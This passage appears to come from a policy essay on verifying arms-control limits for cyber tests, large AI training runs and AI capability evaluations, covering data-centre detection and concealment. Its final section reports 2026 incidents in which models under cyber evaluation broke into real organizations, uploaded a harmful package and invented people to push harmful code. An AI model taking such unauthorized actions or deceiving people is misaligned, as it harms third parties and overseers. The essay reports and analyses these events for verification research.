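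If Mandiant was right, outsiders had obtained a program from a cyber range, which is rare. But they had not observed a test, and the file did not show who had used the program, on what copy of a network or with what result.

Specialists also disagreed about how dangerous CosmicEnergy was. Mandiant considered it a plausible threat to power grids because it resembled tools that had cut off electricity in Ukraine, and because attackers often reuse software written for exercises, according to Industrial Cyber's *CosmicEnergy OT malware linked to Russian emergency response exercises*. Wylie (2023) was less worried in *COSMICENERGY*, an analysis for the industrial security company Dragos. Coding errors kept the program from running properly, it worked only with one specific network configuration, and almost all of one component came from a freely available library. Wylie thought the program was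 probably meant for training or for developing ways to detect attacks.

These views are compatible, since someone could repair a training tool and use it as a weapon. But they suggest that classifying cyber weapons by their technical properties, which Reinhold and Reuter favor, would be difficult, because both companies could examine the software itself and its purpose remained uncertain.

### Was Ukraine a test ground?

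On December 23, 2015, the hacking group Sandworm cut off power to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine for up to six hours. On December 17, 2016, the group disconnected a transmission substation near Kyiv, and the operators took 75 minutes to restore power. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers with using destructive malware.

Some analysts saw these attacks partly as tests. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 report on the malware from the Kyiv attack, said that many elements looked like "more of a proof of concept" than a use of everything the malware could do. The malware could have hit several sites at once, and with small changes it would have worked in other countries, but it affected only one substation. Park and Walstrom thought the 2015 campaign was as much about learning as about causing a blackout, because the hackers had also flooded a power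 company's call center and tampered with equipment needed for recovery, which looked like exploration.

Dragos changed its view of the Kyiv attack after its researcher Joe Slowik reexamined the malware in 2019 and concluded that the hackers had wanted to do far more damage. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* reports that they tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems and disable devices that protect equipment from power surges. If this had worked, the outage might have lasted months, although Slowik noted that other safeguards might have prevented physical damage. The attempt failed because the code had errors and the hackers reached fewer systems than they intended. Dragos now describes the blackout as only the first stage of a more ambitious attack.

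Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* also treats both operations as real sabotage that fell short. The hackers spent 19 months on the first and 31 months on the second, and both times the operators restored power by switching to manual control.

The evidence that the 2016 case was simply an attack is stronger than the evidence that it was a test. The main reason to call it a test was its small effect, and Slowik's account explains that just as well. The 2015 case is less clear, but Park and Walstrom themselves list several political motives, including discouraging foreign investment in Ukrainian shale gas. The hackers certainly learned from the 2015 operation, in which they entered the commands by hand, and a year later they had malware that could do this automatically. But attackers can learn from any operation, whatever its purpose, and no instrument can detect whether they meant it as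 a test.

The Ukrainian cases support the claim that preparations can be visible. In October 2014, 14 months before the first blackout, the security company iSight reported that Sandworm was targeting energy providers. Maschmeyer found that all the power companies affected in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months in advance, but none reported it or acted on it. Better reporting might have prevented that attack, even if the intrusion looked like ordinary spying.

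The best example of a live trial comes from the months before Sandworm's next major operation. On June 27, 2017, the group activated NotPetya, malware that destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and spread to 65 countries. Maschmeyer describes two earlier steps that look like trials. Between January and March, the group tested a new way of spreading malware on two financial institutions. In May, it released a program called XData through the Ukrainian software company it later used for NotPetya. XData infected 134 victims and caused little disruption. The Ukrainian security expert Victor Zhora has speculated that XData was a "proof of concept".

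People did notice XData. On May 19, more than five weeks before NotPetya, a group that tracks ransomware posted that 91 percent of the previous day's victims were in Ukraine. If Ukraine's usual share were 2 percent, as in the earlier example, the divergence would be about 4.7, eleven times that of the 20 percent week. Rowe and colleagues wanted analysts to look for this kind of national bias. But XData looked like ordinary criminal ransomware, and its connection to a larger attack became clear only afterwards.

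The hackers apparently did not learn enough from the trial, either. According to forensic evidence that Maschmeyer cites, they underestimated how far NotPetya would spread, and it hit Russian targets such as the oil company Rosneft. Rowe and colleagues were right that cyber weapons are hard to predict, but that is true after small live trials as well as after tests on a range.

### Accidental traces and dependable signatures

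The four questions about testing have the following answers in these cases:

| Case | Could the developer do without the visible step? | Could outsiders measure it? | Did it look different from other activity? | Was there time to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian president's website, July 2008 | Probably | Yes, as it happened | No, it looked like political harassment | Yes, about two weeks |
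| Tools of the Triton group, from 2013 | Yes, by testing privately | Yes, but only in one testing environment | Not until FireEye had the tools from the plant | No, the link came after the attack |
| CosmicEnergy, December 2021 | Yes, an exercise does not require an upload | The program, but not its use | No, its purpose is still uncertain | Unclear, since no attack is known |
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Probably, if these were tests | Yes, through the blackouts | No, the effects were those of an attack | Only for later victims |
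| XData, May 2017 | Probably | Yes, within a day | No, it looked like ordinary ransomware | Yes, more than five weeks |

None of these traces was both unavoidable and distinctive. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground however careful the tester is, but nobody had to upload CosmicEnergy to a public scanner, and the Triton group's tester could have worked where FireEye would not find the files. These traces were accidental, like the Expedition Cloud leak, whereas a treaty needs a signature that the tester cannot avoid producing.

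A dependable signature also makes the absence of a detection informative. If the CTBTO's network records no suspicious event, governments can be fairly confident that nobody has carried out an ordinary underground test above about 500 tons. Finding no new weapon in malware scanners is less informative, because testers may not have used the scanners. For the same reason, nobody can say what share of all cyber tests the known cases represent.

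Accidental traces may become rarer as companies publish them. Dragos warned in its 2017 report that publishing an analysis can give attackers feedback on how defenders detect them. A cyber tester may then only have to stop using one service to avoid leaving the same trace. Nuclear testers can learn from published research too, but even decoupling, which requires setting off the explosion in a huge cavity, only weakens the seismic waves.

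Late discoveries also make a treaty harder to enforce. Borghard and Lonergan argued that a penalty deters less when it comes long after the violation, and that a government which discovers cheating still has to convince the treaty's other members. The Triton case illustrates both problems. FireEye published its findings more than five years after the user's first known tests, and it withheld some evidence because it was sensitive.

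### Could governments build a signature for cyber tests?

Nuclear monitoring once seemed hopeless too. The historian John Maurer recalls in *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018) that the United States proposed an international authority in 1946 to control uranium from the mine onward. Verification looked so difficult that no weaker arrangement seemed able to catch cheaters. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and some people predicted that arms control would never succeed.

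Governments then solved the problem gradually. American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. In 1958, experts in Geneva recommended a seismic network to narrow the area inspectors would have to search. Satellites took longer. American engineers were considering them in 1946, but early attempts to transmit television pictures from orbit produced blurry images, so the CIA developed cameras whose film returned to Earth by parachute. Governments also had to accept satellites flying over their territory, an issue the Outer Space Treaty settled only in 1967.

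Maurer concludes in The National Interest that today's ability to monitor nuclear weapons does not come from the weapons' technical characteristics. This is a useful warning against declaring cyber monitoring impossible after a few decades, but it goes too far for nuclear tests. In 1949, the aircraft picked up radioactive material that the explosion had put into the air, and seismologists spent the following decades learning to interpret waves that every underground test produces. New instruments and institutions made these signals more useful but did not create them. Maurer acknowledges that cyber technology is very different and that any solutions will be too.

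Outsiders have little chance of detecting a cyber test on a closed range, because from outside it resembles any other computing. A trial on a live target is easier to detect, because its traffic crosses networks that belong to other people, and an attack on a power grid can cause a blackout that anyone can observe. Governments could make detection easier still by sharing traffic records and requiring companies to report intruders. The Ukrainian power companies did not report intruders in 2015.

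The 1963 test ban is a possible model, since it covered only the places where outsiders had a good chance of detecting a violation. A comparable cyber agreement could ban countries from disrupting each other's power grids for any reason. Investigators would still have to find out who caused a blackout, but nobody would have to prove whether it was a test or an attack. Such an agreement would probably move more testing onto closed ranges, much as the 1963 treaty moved nuclear testing underground. Seismologists could still detect the underground explosions, but no one has found an equivalent way to observe a closed range.

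## What outsiders can see of a large AI training run

Training a leading AI model takes far more equipment than rehearsing a cyberattack. The developer needs tens of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, a large building to house them, a power supply to match, and cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph much of this equipment.

### Closer to production than to testing

A training run is more like making the material for a bomb than testing one, because it produces a finished model, whereas a nuclear test uses up the device.

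Treaty proposals often treat a training run like a weapons test anyway. *Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk, would limit the size of training runs and cites the 1963 test ban as a precedent. *If you can't trust then verify*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, instead compares AI chips with fissile material, because both are scarce physical inputs that governments could track. Centrifuges may be a closer match, because they can be reused, as chips can, while a bomb uses up its uranium. The same centrifuges can also enrich uranium for either a reactor or a weapon.

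Proposals for verifying AI focus on training because it is where AI depends most visibly on physical equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for basing verification on computing power: advanced AI needs it, outsiders can detect it, governments can restrict access to it, inspectors can measure it, and only a few companies have enough of it. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also focused on verifying large-scale training and concluded that, with some preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control.

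Late detection matters more for a training run than for a nuclear test, because the run produces the model itself, while a state still has to build usable weapons after a test. But other countries have more time to notice a run than an explosion. A 90-day run gives them 90 days, and the data center takes much longer to build.

Production also calls for a different kind of monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programs, uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Inspectors still have to go inside a plant to find out what it is making.

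### The traces of a large run

Wasil and colleagues list signs that a government could look for in another country without that country's permission, including customs records, large payments, satellite images, electricity use and reports from insiders.

Many of these signs appear long before the run. Buying the chips may cause a sudden jump in imports that stands out in customs data. Builders then clear land, put up the halls and connect them to the grid. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Employees, contractors and neighbors will also know about the site, and some may talk.

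During the run, the chips turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, which the cooling equipment releases outdoors, where infrared sensors can detect it. Wasil and colleagues also suggest estimating the amount of computing from electricity use, but warn that coarse readings may reveal only large violations.

### From arithmetic operations to megawatts

Developers measure a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which an agreement's rules would apply. One example is a run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the assumed speed here is 40 percent of that maximum. The assumed power draw is 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

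FLOP per chip in 90 days = 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^21

Chips = 10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

Power = 32,000 × 1.3 kW ≈ 42 MW

A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 7,900 chips and 10 MW.

The assumed speed is right for calculations with 16-bit numbers. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the American AI safety institute MIRI, gives figures that work out to 0.99 × 10^15 such operations per second for each H100. But as far as Epoch AI can establish in its *Methodology*, most of the largest runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. If utilization stayed at 40 percent, the 90-day run would then need only 16,000 chips and 21 MW.

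The 40 percent figure is less certain. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the same figure as an illustration in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and note that developers generally do not publish their real figures.

The power figure is close to the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or 1.28 per chip. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts for such a server during training, or 1.05 per chip. Neither figure includes cooling. With Epoch AI's allowances for networking, cooling and other overheads, the whole site would need about 56 to 65 MW. The 42 MW in the example could therefore be off by a factor of about two in either direction.

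How visible a banned run would be depends heavily on where governments set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found four proposals for international agreements that name a size above which they would ban training. One chose 10^24 FLOP, one 10^25 and two 10^27. On the assumptions above, runs of these sizes would need the following:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Over 90 days | Over a year |
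|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 chips, 0.4 MW | 80 chips, 0.1 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 chips, 4 MW | 790 chips, 1 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 chips, 42 MW | 7,900 chips, 10 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 chips, 420 MW | 79,000 chips, 100 MW |

The largest AI data centers of late 2026 are far bigger than the example requires. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of the computing equipment at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the most computing capacity, equal to about 1.1 million H100 chips. If all of Colossus 2 worked on a single run at the example's speed per H100, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than three days.

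The size of the largest runs is harder to establish than the size of the largest sites. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with about 10^25 FLOP, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computing used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. If that growth has continued, the largest runs would now use around 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s over 90 days. This extrapolation suggests that 10^26 FLOP is no longer an extreme size.

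### Finding and measuring the buildings

The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI maps large AI data centers from public sources. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements, permits and earlier finds, then look for the sites in satellite images. When they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

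According to Epoch AI, the combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling is also the best clue to the site's size. Researchers count the units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

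The method doesn't always work well. Estimates based on equipment specifications can be off by up to a factor of two, though Epoch AI reckons that 80 percent of its estimates of computing power in megawatts are within a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings are harder to assess because they can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

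In November 2025, Epoch AI's map of data centers covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put the map's coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Even at the top of that range, a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity would be missing. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later, so much of the missing capacity probably isn't hidden. The map is also the work of one team using public sources, and an intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants could presumably find more.

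Satellite images are particularly useful for checking what companies say about sites whose location is known. The Federation of American Scientists examined two such sites, the first a 100 MW data center that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations. The steel seems to have been nearly complete only around August. Khazna had originally promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase.

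The other site was the original Colossus in Memphis, which then belonged to xAI. The Federation of American Scientists used it to show how an analyst can recognize substations, generators and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's estimates of the site's power, based on the cooling equipment, ranged widely, from about 200 to 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW.

Outsiders also caught a violation at Colossus from the air. xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company removed the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Anyone flying over could count the turbines because they stand outdoors.

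The study examined only two sites, both already known to the public, so it did not test whether analysts could find a secret one. The Federation of American Scientists doubted that analysts could do so reliably from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI's find in Mississippi is consistent with that doubt, since its researchers knew which county to search.

### How small a site can be

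An automated search might cover a much larger area. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses are too few to establish a detection limit. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The share of real sites found also does not measure the false alarms that a search of a whole country would produce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest reliably detectable site is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, but acknowledge that this estimate rests on this single analysis. They add that a more determined search or an intelligence agency might find smaller sites.

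Detection should get harder at around that size because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and smaller data centers can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where a large array of cooling towers would look odd. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

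| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | No concealment | Active concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size | Mostly detectable | Outsiders cannot rule out a hidden site |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Hard to distinguish | Harder still |
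| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a unit the size of a shipping container | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |

Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centers than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low, but investigators could work through that many. The records would also show other steady users of power, such as smelters, chemical plants and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers, and millions of American businesses use power on a similar scale. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation or a spy to get the records, and the records would not cover a site that generates its own electricity.

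The effect of concealment is much less certain, because few people have studied it. Koopmanschap and Barten use chip sales to estimate a rough upper bound on the number of hidden chips. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. This bound doesn't rule out much, since the 90-day example needs only 32,000 chips.

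The example run is close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. A developer in a hurry would need a 42 MW site, which is large enough to detect unless the operator hides it well. A developer who took a year would need only 7,900 H100s, slightly below the estimated limit, and 8-bit arithmetic would cut that to about 4,000. Better training methods, or spreading the run over several sites, could reduce the size of each site further.

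### Capacity and activity

The evidence so far is about finding data centers. A satellite image can show that a data center exists and roughly how much computing it can do, but not whether its chips are training a new model, running a finished one for customers or doing something unrelated to AI. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the sites on its map to "experiment on, train, and deploy AI models". Companies can do all of this in the same halls.

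Outsiders often do not know which company is using a data center. AI companies rent capacity from cloud providers under contracts that are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's capacity at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but marks its identification of the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative.

Thermal images can show whether a data center is running. The British company SatVu sells such images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, and claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they reveal when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before any public announcement. That would help an analyst estimate when a training run could begin. But chips give off heat whatever they are computing, so the images can't show whether a data center is training a model.

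Electricity use is somewhat more informative. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so hour by hour it resembles a steady industrial load, while inference varies with user requests. A flat load is therefore evidence of training, but only weak evidence, because one building can run both training and inference and many factories also have flat loads.

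In AI training, the closest equivalent to a seismic wave is a rhythm in power demand. In each step of a run, the chips first calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. They do this in unison, so the whole site's demand rises and falls, typically about once a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that the Virginia utility Dominion recorded a similar rhythm, with one cycle every 2.5 seconds, in a year of measurements on its grid. Observers first mistook it for a stability problem, but further analysis traced it to the work inside data centers.

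Such swings can travel across an entire interconnected grid, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), and engineers have methods for locating their source. In principle, then, sensors far from the site could measure a signal from a training run. But Dominion was measuring its own grid, in a region with many known data centers, while a foreign government would need access to sensors on its rival's network. The signal may also fade even if no one tries to hide it. Nuclear testers have no everyday reason to reduce the shaking they cause, but large power swings can damage the grid, so utilities have begun to limit them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite Southern Company, an American utility, which caps swings at this frequency at 10 MW for each facility.

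A meter at the site would give a much clearer reading. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the rhythm of power use in training even as it drifts. In simulated power data, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Other machinery with a similar cycle could also set off the detector. The operator's government would have to allow the meter, so the method is suited to a cooperative agreement and not to watching from abroad.

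For a government without that access, observing a data center is more like watching a nuclear test site than recording an explosion. The building looks the same from above whether the work inside is permitted or banned, as do the tunnels at Lop Nor.

Outsiders who know a country's capacity can still rule out some training runs. A site with 10 MW of H100s cannot complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If outsiders were confident that a country had only a few such sites, they could be fairly confident that it was not training the largest models at home. They cannot rule this out for the countries with the most chips. The 96 sites on Epoch AI's map have 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment in total, enough to host the 42 MW example about 360 times.

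## Whether AI capability evaluations can be seen

A capability evaluation is the closest thing in AI to a weapons test, because it shows what a model can do. It needs much less equipment than a training run.

### How an evaluation works

Testers often evaluate a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise. They hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on one machine in a network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. They let the model choose its method, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They also usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, to see what it can do without them.

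The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a longer exercise called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the exercise, which takes place on a cyber range that imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model plans the attack, runs commands and reads the results without help, while the testers record how many steps it completes. They repeat the exercise because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. AISI reported that a late version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

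A state that rehearses an attack on a range learns whether one weapon works on one target. An evaluation like The Last Ones measures a general ability to attack networks. But the result may not carry over to a real target, because AISI's ranges have no active defenders and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

### How little computing it takes

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AISI allows 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives rules of thumb for turning tokens into arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) that the model uses for each token:

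Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × training tokens

Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × N × tokens processed

Few leading developers publish the numbers these formulas need, but the Chinese company DeepSeek does. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the V4-Pro model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and that its main training covered 33 trillion tokens. AISI has tested the same model on The Last Ones.

Training: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

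One attempt: 2 × 49 billion × 100 million ≈ 9.8 × 10^18 FLOP

Training therefore took about a million times as much computing as one attempt. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 chip, training would take about 6.7 million chip-hours and the attempt about seven. The attempt would probably take longer in practice, since chips tend to be less efficient when a model writes one token at a time. Even if the estimate for the attempt is 100 times too low, it needs only a ten-thousandth of the computing that training did.

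The prices are correspondingly low. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt costs $1.19 with V4-Pro, and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

A thorough evaluation needs many attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a set of 71 hacking tasks. AISI gave each model every task five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. If V4-Pro used all its tokens on every attempt, the set would take 17.75 billion tokens and 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.02 percent of the compute used to train it. Fifty H100s could finish the set in about a day.

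Evaluations are likely to use more computing in future. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raises the success rate on its cyber tasks by about the same amount, so the computing needed to find the limit of a model's ability grows exponentially. Large developers also run many evaluations: Anthropic had 141,006 runs to check when it reviewed its cyber evaluations in July 2026. That many runs of V4-Pro, at 100 million tokens each, would have taken about a seventh as much computing as its training. But a developer can spread evaluations over many months and sites, whereas the chips in a training run have to work together.

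### What an outsider could measure

A developer can skip formal evaluations, because people also learn what a model can do by using it for ordinary work. A state's hackers could try a model in their next operation without a formal evaluation, though they might underestimate it. McFadyen and colleagues found that some abilities appear only when a model has a large token budget, and that tests with small budgets underestimate newer models the most.

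If the developer does run an evaluation, it can use machines already used for other work. According to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident, one research environment at the company supplied isolated computers for both training and evaluation. Fifty H100s draw about 65 kilowatts, which would be too little to notice in a data center that draws 100 megawatts. An evaluation also lacks the regular swings in power demand that a large training run can produce.

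From outside, an evaluation looks like any other use of the model. Even someone who could read the model's instructions might misjudge their purpose. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI platform asked commercial models to analyze an attacker's commands while it was investigating an intrusion in July 2026. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. An evaluation of hacking ability involves much the same material.

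Detecting an evaluation also gives less warning than detecting a training run. Testers can evaluate a partly trained model, but the final evaluation comes when the model is finished, and a model that passes a hacking evaluation can be used for hacking the same day.

In all these respects an evaluation resembles a cyber test on a closed range. Outsiders normally learn the result only if the developer or an outside tester publishes it.

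### Published results and outside testers

Many developers publish results, mainly in system cards, reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, for example, included two tests of whether the model could find unknown flaws in software. Outside testers provide a check on what developers report. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview, and developers let AISI switch off their hacking filters. The British government learns far more from this access than it could from a satellite image, but the companies have to grant it.

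AISI can test some foreign models without asking anyone. The Chinese models V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. AISI found that they performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders can use this gap as a rough forecast, since abilities that closed models have now may be available to everyone in about half a year. But the forecast covers only models that developers choose to release.

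Two American companies also brought in outside reviewers after models broke into real organizations' systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. OpenAI worked with METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. Both companies allowed these reviews voluntarily, and the reviews cover particular incidents, not evaluations in general. Other governments will probably have to rely on whatever becomes public.

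A state's secret program would publish no system card, release no weights and invite no outside reviewers, so outsiders could not observe its evaluations in these ways. Even companies that publish a lot keep some of their most capable models private. The model mainly responsible for the July incident at OpenAI was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. The public learned what the model could do because it had broken into another company.

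### Proving which model the testers had

If a state let foreign inspectors evaluate its best model, the inspectors would have to be sure they were testing the model the state actually used. The state could substitute a weaker one, whose low score would look like compliance.

Knowing the model's name would not be enough to determine its abilities, because a developer may save many versions of the same model during training, and their abilities can differ considerably. AISI received two versions named Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both of AISI's cyber ranges.

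Inspectors could compare file hashes, the digital fingerprints that FireEye used to trace the Triton group's tools. Matching hashes would show that two copies of a model were identical without revealing their contents. But a hash that the host simply handed over would prove very little, so the inspectors would need a reliable one for comparison, taken either when training ended or from the machines where the state runs the model.

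MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper suggests running the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The inspectors could then require proof that the evaluation used the same code and weights as training or everyday use. MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state, which is the kind of host the inspectors would face.

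The host could also make the real model look weak by limiting its tokens, tools or number of attempts. Inspectors would therefore need control over the test conditions as well as proof of the model's identity. Even a perfect evaluation would cover only the model they were given, so a state could let them test one model fairly while keeping a second one undeclared.

### The break-ins of 2026

Several evaluations in 2026 affected outsiders because the models being tested got onto the internet and broke into real organizations' systems. In the first case to become public, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 while trying to solve a cyber evaluation.

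Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible and seemed to be using a tool made for security research, but it didn't know which model was involved. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on July 20, still treated the breach as a cyberattack. OpenAI identified itself as the source on July 21, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

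OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening on its own machines. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation but decided they didn't need to stop it. The company noticed further suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own evaluations. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

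In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July the company had blamed mainly the test setup, but by September it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had complete records and still needed weeks to work out what its models had been doing.

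Meta and Google had similar cases. In August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company's Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems during a test (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN). According to Gizmodo, the confirmation came after a report in The Information, a technology news outlet. Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, which Google confirmed in September after the Wall Street Journal had reported it (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

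The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved the same outside tester, Irregular. In one exercise, its engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real website, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Because the cases share a tester, they are weak evidence of how often evaluations in general escape their test environments.

AISI also had an incident, described in its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given the models internet access so that the test would reflect what a human attacker could do. In 10 of 122 runs, models took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began.

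| Developer or tester | When it happened | Who is known to have noticed first | How the public learned it was a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13 | The victim, by July 16 | OpenAI's statement on July 21 |
| Anthropic (four cases) | From January | Anthropic, in July and August | Anthropic's reports in July and September |
| Google | May | Not reported | Press report in September |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | Press report in August |
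| AISI | July 25–28 | The project's maintainer or AISI's security team | AISI's own report |

No outsider in these accounts recognized an evaluation at the time. Some noticed an attack and rightly treated it as one, because the intrusions were real whatever their purpose. In one of the Anthropic cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The registry didn't need to know who had made the package or why in order to remove it. Only the developers' and testers' records showed that these attacks were part of a test.

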